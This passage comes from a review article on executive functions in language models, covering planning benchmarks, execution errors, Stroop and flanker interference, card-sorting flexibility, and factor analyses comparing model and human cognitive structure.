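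Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The program is short and appears in many textbooks, so writing it is poor evidence of planning. But the result suggests that the models knew the method and failed for some other reason when they had to carry it out move by move.

### One slip in a thousand moves

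The Tower of Hanoi is unforgiving because the number of moves roughly doubles with each disk. Ten disks need 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, the chance of a faultless solution for *n* disks is

*P* = *p*^(2ⁿ − 1)

With 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance for ten disks is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. The table shows how quickly it falls:

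| Disks | Moves | Faultless run at 99% per move | Faultless run at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

If a model makes each move in the Tower of Hanoi correctly 99% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle drops from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight, although it is no worse at any single move. A model with the right plan can therefore start failing abruptly on larger puzzles because of slips in execution. This would also explain why supplying the method did not help, as it should have if the models had lacked a plan.

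A constant rate of slips does not explain everything that Shojaee and colleagues found. It would put the first error at about the same place whatever the size of the puzzle, but in the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with 12. In River Crossing, even a model that got only 80% of its moves right would complete 11 moves about 9% of the time, so near-zero scores suggest a worse problem than occasional slips. The models probably failed to find a plan that followed the rules.

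Shojaee and colleagues also set DeepSeek-R1 to choose the most probable token every time, which removes chance from its output. Its accuracy still collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but not slips in general, since the most probable move can still be wrong.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution using a task that required no planning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and then named one word after another. The model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 steps more than half its runs contained an error.

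The models also became less accurate as the task went on, so the formula's assumption of a constant error rate fails. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more likely the next answer was to be wrong. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters were affected, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were nearly perfect at step 100 when their earlier answers were all correct. The Qwen3 reasoning models were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

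Slips of this kind matter for executive functions, even though they are not failures of planning, because keeping one's place in a long procedure takes working memory. When a model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely, the record of its earlier steps interferes with following the instruction. Something similar happened when Hu and Lewis inserted 1-back answers into a 2-back test.

### Language models against planning programs

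The limits reported in 2023 no longer hold. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems in eight areas, including stacking blocks, running a lift and coordinating planetary rovers. The new Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks and could require more than 1,000 actions, compared with at most five blocks in *PlanBench* (2022), the benchmark that grew out of the work by Valmeekam and Kambhampati.

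The models had one attempt at each problem and no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes. A revision of the study added Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved more problems than any of the planners:

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (an older classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
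| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Random names still make the task harder, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell by only 6%. In its written reasoning, the model identified four of the eight areas from their structure alone, but this gave it little advantage. Its total fell from 104 to 97 in those four areas and from 141 to 134 in the other four. Memory of particular puzzles is therefore a poor explanation for its success.

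The results varied considerably between types of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about preparing sandwiches for children with allergies, while the best planner solved 31. On the rover problems, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, and note that classical planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest one. The planners also need far less computing power.

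In Blocksworld, the model often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method always works and requires little looking ahead. A person who had learned it would need persistence and a good memory for where the blocks are, but not much planning in the psychologist's sense. The scores therefore show that the model can produce very long valid plans, but not that it works out each plan by considering where its actions will lead.

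Later studies in 2026 found weaknesses that tests with random names had missed. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes a search for replacement names that cause as many failures as possible. These names greatly reduced the success of several reasoning models, especially in Blocksworld. On another task, o4-mini succeeded 60% of the time, but 98% when the researchers asked it to translate the names back into sensible ones first. The model could translate the names but usually did not do so unless told to.

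Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, split planning into parts. They gave open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions of eight kinds, such as which actions are possible now or whether a given situation can ever arise. Two abilities explained the pattern of answers best. One is working out what a single action requires and changes. The other is surveying everything that could happen over many actions. The chance of a correct answer was

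*P* = *σ*(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × *σ*(*θ*₂ − *b*₂)

where each *θ* is the model's level on one ability, each *b* is how much of it the question demands, and *σ* turns the difference into a probability. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with 0.9 on the first and 0.2 on the second succeeds only 18% of the time.

Using larger models and written reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second. The study did not include the strongest systems, so this may not apply to them. Even so, a rising score does not necessarily mean that planning as a whole has improved, since the first ability alone can raise it.

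Planning is also harder when the model has to find out which actions are available. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents had to find and combine the right tools from a very large collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 77% of the time and GPT-5.4 52%, and most other models scored below 60%. More capable models have appeared since.

Real projects combine all these demands. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. Sinha and colleagues cite its 2025 finding that the length of task agents complete half the time was doubling every seven months. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To do so, an agent has to divide the work, test the parts and change its approach when a test fails, rather than repeat one known routine. This is much closer to everyday planning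 than moving disks is. But an agent is a model with tools and a program around it, so its success alone does not show what the model contributes.

### What the model does and what its aids do

Written steps make the largest difference. Without them, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four additions in a single answer in the running-total task, while its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, completed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176. DeepSeek-R1 has also had further training, so the written steps may not account for the whole difference between the two DeepSeek models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports a test on a single model, GPT-4o, whose success rate on 40 planning tasks rose from 57.5% to 77.5% when researchers asked it to reason step by step.

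It seems fair to credit the model with these gains, because it has to decide what to write and then use it properly. A place to write is not enough by itself. Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave their models files for recording the situations they had examined and the ones that had led nowhere. Seven of the eight models that could use the files did no better overall than with ordinary written reasoning.

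Tools that run programs also depend on the model to describe the problem correctly. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write a program to list every possible situation, its accuracy on one kind of question fell from 57% to 35%, mostly because the model had described the problem incorrectly. The search itself was reliable, and whenever the program produced a correct list, the model's answer was also correct. Giving the model a complete and correct list raised its accuracy to 70%.

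Other aids take over part of the control. Valmeekam and colleagues selected 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed and used a checking program to point out the errors in each new attempt. Within 15 rounds, the model solved 41 of them, but it solved only 5 of 50 when the problems used misleading names. The checker detected every mistake and determined when the plan was finished, though it did not do the planning. The researchers warn that a human helper can go further and do the planning without realising it. They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioners.

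The extreme case is a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved it with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. A program called the model afresh for every move and gave it the solution method, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted and collected votes until one move led by three. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its errors fall on the same wrong move, the chance of completing *s* moves with a lead of *k* votes is

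*P* = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*)

A model that is right 99.9% of the time would make about 1,000 mistakes in the 1,048,575 moves. With a lead of three votes, its chance of completing all the moves without a mistake is about 99.9%, if errors on separate attempts are independent. The system made no mistakes. The model only had to apply a rule to the current position, while the program kept track of the task and filtered out errors.

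Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools for a related reason. They compare the model to a student taking an integration exam, whose teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. Excluding tools is reasonable for testing what a model can do unaided. But people rarely plan anything long without aids. They make lists, draw diagrams and cross off finished steps, and we do not usually take this as evidence that they cannot plan.

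The standard Tower of Hanoi test helps people by letting them see the disks, so they don't have to remember the current position. A model that has to write out hundreds of moves has no board and must work out where each disk is from its own list. Meyerson and colleagues' program supplied the position every time, so in this respect it was closer to the human test than Shojaee and colleagues' experiment. However, it also supplied the method and the votes, which the human test does not.

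A fair comparison between people and models would give both the same aids and leave both the same decisions. A person who plans on paper still has to choose the next subgoal and notice when the plan has failed. A model that keeps its own notes, writes its own programs and decides when to revise its plan is using aids much as a person does. If the surrounding program makes those decisions, the result is evidence about the whole system rather than the model alone.

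In current agents, the model does some of the planning and the program around it does the rest, and the split is partly a design choice. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes some that commit to a full plan before acting and others that reconsider after every step. In one comparison it cites, on well-defined tasks with data, agents that planned everything first and revised only when necessary were as accurate as those that reconsidered each time, and used between a third and a half as many tokens. To find out how much of the planning the model does, researchers would have to keep the model fixed and remove the program's checks and prompts one at a time. If the model still detected its failures and changed its plan, it would be showing the kind of control that psychologists test with changing rules and misleading cues.

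## Inhibition and switching between rules

An agent that gives up a failing plan has to stop following one rule and start following another. Psychologists test these abilities separately, as inhibition and cognitive flexibility. Several language models with excellent recall have done badly on both. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested memory, inhibition and flexibility in six instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and Qwen2 (7 and 72 billion). They wrote thirty versions of the prompts, because small changes in wording or layout can change a model's score.

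All six models repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about 7. Reversing the digits was harder. With 15 digits, Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 83% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 18% and Qwen2 7B never. People can usually reverse only about 5 digits. The models also beat people on tests that alternate remembering with another task. In one of these, operation span, the model checks a sum such as (5 × 2) + 1 = 8, then receives a number to remember, and repeats these steps before recalling all the numbers. The models scored 92% to 99%, compared with about 53% for people. They performed at roughly the human level only on the n-back test.

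### The letter in the middle

The flanker test gave the models a row of 5 to 11 letters and required one answer if the middle letter was X or C and another if it was V or B. The row XXCXX is congruent because X and C call for the same answer, while BBCBB is incongruent because B and C call for different ones. On incongruent rows, the models were right 40% to 60% of the time, compared with 93% to 96% for people. Even when the models were right, they gave the correct answer a lower probability than on congruent rows.

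Llama 3.1 8B got 94% of congruent rows right and 47% of incongruent ones. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50% on both, so the model was not simply guessing.

The models may have weak inhibition, or they may have trouble finding the middle letter. A person sees it at a glance, but a language model has to work out its position in a string of tokens. Choosing the wrong position doesn't affect the answer on a congruent row, because every letter leads to the same answer. A model that often chose the wrong position would therefore produce the same pattern of scores as one that could not ignore the flankers. Asking the models to name the middle letter of a row such as KTRMP would show how much of the difficulty lies in finding it.

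Written reasoning nearly eliminated the problem. A version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got 91% of incongruent rows right, and turning on reasoning in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its score from 64% to 98.5%. Because the Llama version had also received further training, written reasoning may not explain all of its gain. One model wrote that the middle letter might be "the third in the sequence", which suggests that position was part of the difficulty.

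People take longer to respond when the flankers conflict with the target. The closest counterpart in a reasoning model would be longer reasoning, but de Langis and colleagues found that the reasoning was equally long for congruent and incongruent rows, running to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

### Conflict without response times

Zhang, Qiu and Zhao reported response times for a language model in *Boundaries of executive functions in large language models*. They told GPT-4o to respond as a person would, simulated 120 participants and compared them with 1,970 young adults. The Stroop effect was 89 milliseconds in GPT-4o and 52 milliseconds in the young adults.

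Such a figure is hard to interpret. If a model gives a response time while playing a participant, it is predicting what people do, and its training text contains many descriptions of the Stroop effect. If the time is how long the server took to reply, it is as poor a measure of conflict as it was of planning in Vazquez's experiment. Another test by Zhang and colleagues is also hard to interpret. People were better at remembering the last three digits of a series when each digit stayed on the screen for 1.75 seconds instead of 0.75. GPT-4o showed no difference, but digits in a prompt do not disappear.

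Zhang and colleagues also used perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the tokens it writes:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token *i*))

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 2 means it was as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. GPT-4o's perplexity was higher on incongruent Stroop trials than on congruent ones. Unlike the human participants, it made no mistakes in the go/no-go test, but its perplexity was higher when it had to hold back a response. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as a hidden conflict.

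Their n-back results cast doubt on that interpretation. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 100% at 0-back to 82% at 2-back, yet its perplexity also fell, so it became more certain as it did worse. Perplexity therefore does not reliably indicate how hard a task is for the model. In 39 people, activity in a few brain regions correlated with the model's perplexity on the n-back and switching tests, but only weakly (an absolute correlation of about 0.33). Brain activity showed no such correlation on a test of stopping a response.

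### When "doctor" means "forest"

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured conflict with a closer control. One prompt states that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor", using only the glossary. The correct answer is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" favours "hospital". In the control prompt, a bland word such as "class" replaces "doctor", while the two candidate answers stay the same. The measure is

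*S* = log *p*(forest) − log *p*(hospital)

interference = average *S* with bland words − *S* with "doctor"

In Gemma 2 2B Instruct, *S* was 16.6 with bland words and 8.0 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.6. The model still gave "forest" a much higher probability than "hospital". Similarly, most adults taking the Stroop test give the right answer when the word and ink color conflict, but take longer.

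Wang tested 176 redefinitions on 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Every model showed interference, averaging between 1.31 and 2.71, which means the familiar word made the correct answer 4 to 15 times less likely relative to the habitual one. Interference was greater when the habitual association was stronger, except for words redefined as their opposites, such as "small" meaning "big". Larger models and instruction-tuned ones showed less interference.

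Wang then ran a causal intervention on five models with 1 or 2 billion parameters, using only the opposites. The intervention copied activations from the control prompt into the conflict prompt at three places: the word that the prompt defines, its new meaning, and the later mention of the word in the question. This restored between 92% and 106% of the lost preference for the correct answer. When the activations for the new meaning came from a different item, recovery was lower in all 142 cases, and on average the models did worse than with no intervention.

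All these interventions made the habitual answer less likely, but only the one that also preserved support for the correct answer succeeded. Weakening the habitual answer was therefore not enough for these models, which is relevant to the dispute over whether people need a separate ability to suppress responses or only need to hold the goal firmly.

But the experiment cannot settle the dispute. Copying the activations at both mentions of "small" is almost the same as replacing the word with a neutral one, which removes the conflict rather than helping the model resolve it. The activations from a different item usually carried a different new meaning, so we would expect them to reduce support for the right answer.

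### Colour words in long lists

The classic Stroop test requires a model that can process images. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave it to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, which PNAS Nexus published in June 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*. Each image contained 1 to 40 words, and the model had to read the words or name the colours they were printed in. Some lists were congruent, some incongruent and some mixed. Neutral office words and strings of the letter X served as controls.

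GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly on incongruent lists of 5 words, 57% on lists of 10 and 15% on lists of 40, according to the PNAS Nexus news release *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed accurate on longer lists than GPT-4o but fell to 24% with 40 words. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that, with 20 words, GPT-4o scored 22% and Claude 76%. People stay at around 95% even in tests that last up to an hour.

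In mixed lists, the models' accuracy on the incongruent words fell almost to zero. Dolan reports accuracy of 1% for GPT-4o with both 20 and 40 words, and 10% for Claude with 40. These lower figures probably come from the mixed lists.

The controls make the Stroop result better evidence of weak inhibition than the flanker test. According to the study's abstract in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, accuracy remained excellent on congruent lists and nearly perfect for reading words. Patel told Dolan that the models also named the colours of the X strings almost perfectly. The models could therefore identify the colours and keep their place in the list. They failed when the word named a different colour, writing the word instead of the colour it was printed in.

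The model made such errors even when it knew what the test required. In January 2025 the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten colour words, each printed in a colour other than the one it named, without any instructions. The model identified the image as a Stroop test and listed how the words and colours were paired, but got three of the ten colours wrong. Three-year-olds sorting cards can similarly fail to follow a rule they know.

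The percentages are calculated per word, so a longer list does not lower them just by giving more chances for error. Each word must have become harder. This may be because a model that has given the word instead of the colour a few times is more likely to keep doing so, much as some models drift into a 1-back rule during a 2-back test. Researchers could check this by planting correct or incorrect answers early in the list.

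An ambiguous question could also cause such errors. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports tests of six models with the question "What color is the word in this image?", which can mean the colour of the ink or the colour the word names. Most of the models did much worse on incongruent images. Rewording the question for one of them, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, changed the size of the interference but did not eliminate it, so ambiguity is only part of the explanation.

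In September 2025 Patel and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to TechRadar, they found only slight improvements. These models are more than a year old, so their results are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

### Whether the architecture is to blame

Patel and colleagues attribute the collapse to the transformer's design. They argue that in people, a goal can prioritize the relevant response from the start and suppress the habitual one. A transformer has no separate mechanism for this, and its attention imposes only a "soft constraint", which reduces the word's influence without blocking it.

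It is true that attention never excludes anything completely. It turns the result of each comparison into a weight with an exponential function, which is always above zero. Suppose that the relevant item scores *d* points higher than each of *n* equal competitors. Its share of the attention is then

*w* = 1 / (1 + *n*·e^(−*d*))

With a lead of 4 points, the relevant item gets 93% of the attention among 4 other items but only 58% among 39. A lead that works for a list of 5 words could therefore fail for a list of 40. But with a lead of 8 points, the item gets 99% even among 39 others. Training can increase the lead, so the softness of attention does not by itself prevent a transformer from handling 40 words.

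Patel accepts this, at least in practice. "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," Patel told Dolan, adding that with more training data they could probably handle even longer lists. If more training would be enough, the architecture does not rule out success. The remaining argument is that the training would teach a model to control its responses only in this particular task, whereas people have a general form of control that does not depend on heavy training.

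Executive functions are general by definition, and longer Stroop lists cannot test whether a model's control is general. Researchers would have to train a model on the Stroop test and see whether it also got better at ignoring flankers or following redefined words. To attribute failures to the architecture, they would also need to compare transformers with systems that have a built-in control mechanism and the same training. Human control also takes years to develop, so needing training does not by itself show that a model lacks a control mechanism.

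Differences between models are another reason for doubt. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an association test in which models sort words into categories that are paired either stereotypically, such as men with careers, or the other way round. The reversed pairing lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and barely affected GPT-5. All three are transformers, so the basic architecture cannot explain the differences. Size may matter too, since *CogBattery* (2026) reports that models with at least 27 billion parameters come much closer to people on a text version of the Stroop test than smaller models do.

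### Whether running code evades the test

In its "Thinking" mode, GPT-5 can get a perfect score on the Stroop lists by writing and running a program to do the task. Patel objects that any strategy that removes the need to suppress the word defeats the purpose of the test. People can also cheat, for example by blurring their vision until they can't read the words.

Patel is right about inhibition. A program that reads the colour of the pixels has no habit of reading words, so its success is not evidence that the model can suppress that habit.

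Patel also counts written reasoning as a way of avoiding the task, which is less convincing. A model that writes "the word is RED, the ink is blue" still has to get the colour from the image while the word competes with it. This is something like a person muttering "colour, not word" before each answer. On the flanker test, though, a model that copies out the letters one by one and counts to the middle has broken the problem into easier ones, as a person would by covering the flankers with a hand.

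In a broader sense, avoiding a temptation is also a form of control. Someone who leaves their phone in another room to work is pursuing a goal, even though they no longer have to resist looking at it. By that standard, a model that recognised the conflict and chose to write a program would deserve some credit, but only if it did so reliably. Patel says that a few of the models were inconsistent about using code, although they tended to solve the task perfectly when they did. Their weakness was in deciding whether to use code, which is closer to an executive function than running the program is.

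### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

To test flexibility, de Langis and colleagues turned the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test into text. The model read a description such as "two red triangles" and matched it to one of four options, such as "one red circle" or "four blue triangles". After each of the 102 cards, it was told whether its choice was correct. The rule was to match by colour, shape or number, and it changed without warning after 10 to 15 cards. Two models that accept images, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 32B, received pictures of the cards.

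| Model | Correct, basic prompt | Correct, with a strategy | Perseverative errors, basic prompt | Other errors, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 28% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 50% | 4% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 34% | 7% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 31% | 41% | 9% | 60% |
| Qwen2 7B | 30% | 39% | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen2 72B | 32% | 48% | 8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 41% | 38% | 7% | 52% |
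| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 34% | 35% | 9% | 57% |
| Healthy adults | 77% | – | 12% | 9% |

In a person, scores as low as the models' would be consistent with clinical impairment. Yet the models rarely made perseverative errors, the kind the test is best known for, in which the test-taker keeps using an old rule. This isn't a sign of flexibility, because most of the models never properly learned the old rule. Some improved slightly over the first few cards under a new rule and then got worse again.

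The models were also not picking one of the three rules at random. That would give the right answer a third of the time, close to what most of them scored, but it would also match the old rule almost as often. The models must often have chosen cards that fitted no rule, unless de Langis and colleagues counted perseveration more narrowly. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which most models scored below 30% on card sorting and their choices did not match their rules.

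The prompt with a strategy included advice to keep the same rule after a correct answer and change it after an incorrect one. Following this advice requires remembering only the last answer and the feedback on it. A model that did so would make two errors on average each time the rule changed. The error on the first card is unavoidable, and a random switch to another rule is right only half the time, which adds one more error on average. With at least 10 cards per rule, the model would score 80% or more. Of the models in the table, Qwen2 72B came closest, with 52% when the advice also had clear headings.

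These models failed to apply the advice even though they could have repeated it word for word. All six text-only models became less accurate as the conversation grew longer.

Written reasoning helped much less here than on the flanker test. The reasoning version of Llama 8B scored 14% with the basic prompt, less than half the ordinary version's score, and 29% with the strategy. Qwen3-8B did better, with 47% and 53%, but de Langis and colleagues compared it with the older Qwen2 7B, so reasoning may not be the cause. Many of the reasoning texts reached the 30,000-token limit without an answer, and some described cards that did not exist. After feedback that its last answer was correct, Qwen3-8B wrote "But maybe the rule changed?", although the instructions were to keep the rule in that case.

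A flanker question takes one answer, whereas card sorting requires the model to carry a conclusion from one card to the next a hundred times. Reasoning also had mixed effects on the memory tests. It helped the 8-billion-parameter models reverse lists of digits but did not improve their scores on reading span, a test in which the model judges sentences while remembering words.

### Card sorting at the human level

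Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, reached the opposite conclusion with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a version with 64 cards in which the rule changed only after ten correct answers in a row. Each model took the test ten times in each condition, and 30 people took it for comparison. The table gives the average number of times that they completed such a run of ten:

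| | Text, answer only | Text, written reasoning | Images, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

People averaged 4.7. With pictures and no written reasoning, the models managed at most 0.2.

Models that answer immediately fail in both studies, but the studies disagree about what written reasoning can do. This is probably because de Langis and colleagues tested small reasoning models, with about 8 billion parameters, that often lost track of their reasoning, while Hao and colleagues used some of the most capable models of 2024. Hao and colleagues also kept each rule in force until the model had mastered it, whereas de Langis and colleagues changed it after 10 to 15 cards whether or not the model had. Testing both groups of models with both procedures would show how much this difference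 matters.

GPT-4o and Claude did perseverate in the answer-only attempts with text. GPT-4o completed a run of ten in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 11.6 perseverative errors across all 10. A model cannot persist with an old rule until the rule changes, which happens only after a run of ten, so all of these errors must come from those 3 attempts. That is an average of about 39 errors in each, with some 50 cards left to sort. By the same calculation, Claude averaged about 32 in each of 5 attempts. When these models learned a rule, they kept using it long after it stopped working, as some patients with frontal damage do.

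Hao and colleagues found that Claude made 6.3 perseverative errors when it reasoned in writing, compared with 6.9 for people. The similarity is less impressive because about five of the errors in each score are almost unavoidable. The rule changes five times without warning, and the first card after each change almost always produces a perseverative error.

To check for memorisation, Hao and colleagues disguised the test as a task about alien planetary systems, with orbits in place of shapes, gases in place of colours and moons in place of numbers. The results were much the same, so the models were not relying on memory of the usual wording, though they might still have recognised the structure of a famous test. The models could also imitate patients with poor cognitive flexibility when told to, which Hao and colleagues take as a hint that the models' architecture resembles the brain's. It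 is at least as likely that the models had learned to do this from descriptions of such patients.

Switching is easier when the participant knows which rule applies. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, participants judged either a digit's size or whether it was odd or even, depending on its colour. People were slower after a change of rule. In blocks that mixed the two rules, GPT-4o was no slower after a change than after a repetition, but its response times are as hard to interpret here as in the Stroop test.

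Letting a model write out its reasoning is easier to justify in card sorting than in the Stroop test, because people also work out the sorting rule by thinking and the test doesn't require automatic answers. But a person has to remember which rules have failed, while a model can look them up in its written reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched rules as well as people did when it had this record, but not without it, even though every card, answer and piece of feedback was still in its context window.

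## Whether the abilities form one system, as in people

Psychologists infer executive functions from how scores on many tests vary together, that is, whether people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another. The models that De Langis and colleagues tested repeated long lists of digits but did badly when the letters around a target conflicted with it. This difference does not show that memory and control are separate abilities in language models, because one test may be harder than the other, and equally good scores on both would not show that they depend on one system.

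### What a shared ability looks like

Suppose researchers give a large group four tests, two of working memory (digit span and n-back) and two of inhibition (Stroop and flanker). The table shows invented correlations for three possible outcomes:

| Pair of tests | Separate working-memory and inhibition factors | One general factor | Two related factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span and n-back | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
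| Stroop and flanker | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Either memory test with either inhibition test | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first two rows are the same in every column, so only the last row distinguishes the outcomes. If each test has a loading *λ* on its ability and the two abilities correlate at *φ*, the expected correlation between two tests is

*r* = *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ × *φ*

All the loadings here are 0.8, and *φ* is 1 for two tests of the same ability. The *φ* between working memory and inhibition is 0 in the first outcome, 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Miyake and colleagues found values between 0.42 and 0.63 in students, so people are closest to the third outcome.

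Language models differ from one another far more than students do. Some have hundreds of times as many parameters as others, so a sample of models is more like a group that includes both toddlers and adults. Height and vocabulary would correlate in such a group because both increase with age. Similarly, if two abilities each correlate at 0.7 with model size and are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

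Researchers can adjust statistically for model size, but if larger models do better because they have a better general system of control, the adjustment also removes evidence of that system.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

The first studies of this kind used ordinary benchmarks. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models, including versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text). Together, the factors explained 82% of the variation in scores, but the statistical model fitted poorly.

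Two versions of InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor, while the next best model scored 1.0. With so few models, those two could account for much of the correlation between the reasoning tasks.

Two tests of bias and truthfulness also loaded strongly on the reasoning factor. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model has to work out the answers to these questions rather than rely on stored knowledge that may mislead it. This resembles inhibition, but the set included no standard inhibition tests for comparison.

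In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample of 591 models. Scores on their 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of mental ability in people. A general factor explained 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people. They had also expected to find four narrower abilities, but found only one, which combined specialised knowledge with reading.

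The general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Ilić and Gignac note that their tests were more reliable than most human tests and covered a narrower range of abilities, and both differences may have strengthened the factor.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found an even stronger general factor, which explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks.

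*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that such factors are often proxies for model size. It proposes a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, with some measurement error. On data from a public leaderboard, the statistical model had no dominant general factor and did better on measures of fit that penalise complexity. A strong general factor may therefore come largely from analysing small and large language models together. These analyses included no set of executive function tests, so they could not have found a separate working-memory or inhibition factor.

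### Similar effects, different errors

*CogBattery* comes much closer to the studies that psychologists do with people. The researchers gave 13 tests to 54 open-weight models, which are models whose parameters anyone can download. The models had between 0.36 and 141 billion parameters and came from 23 families, such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma. All but three answered without written reasoning. The tests came from five areas of psychology:

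- working memory: digit span, n-back and operation span
- cognitive control: Stroop, flanker and go/no-go
- episodic memory: learning a word list, recognising studied words among related ones, and remembering who said something
- social reasoning: predicting what someone with a false belief will do, and following what people think about one another's thoughts
- metacognition, or judging one's own answers: rating confidence and placing bets

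The researchers compared the models with human data from each test's original study. This let them compare both the kinds and the number of errors that models and people made. The table gives the main measure for each working-memory and control test, in per cent or percentage points. The last column covers the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters that answered without written reasoning.

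| Measure | People | All 54 models | Nine large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span: forward accuracy minus backward accuracy | 4.7 | 41.9 | 19.8 |
| 2-back: false alarms on ordinary letters | 7.1 | 32.8 | 42.2 |
| Operation span: letters recalled correctly | 76.3 | 58.2 | 90.6 |
| Stroop: extra errors on incongruent trials | 5.1 | 37.1 | 9.4 |
| Flanker: extra errors on incongruent trials | 5.9 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
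| Go/no-go: responses when none was required | 21.4 | 25.4 | 0 |

On the 2-back test, both people and models wrongly answered "match" more often for lures, which match a letter at the wrong distance, than for ordinary letters. They may not make this mistake for the same reason, however. The models also answered "match" for about a third of the ordinary letters, and they hardly distinguished lures from true matches. Their rate of "match" answers was only 4.8 percentage points higher for true matches than for lures, compared with 36.7 points in people.

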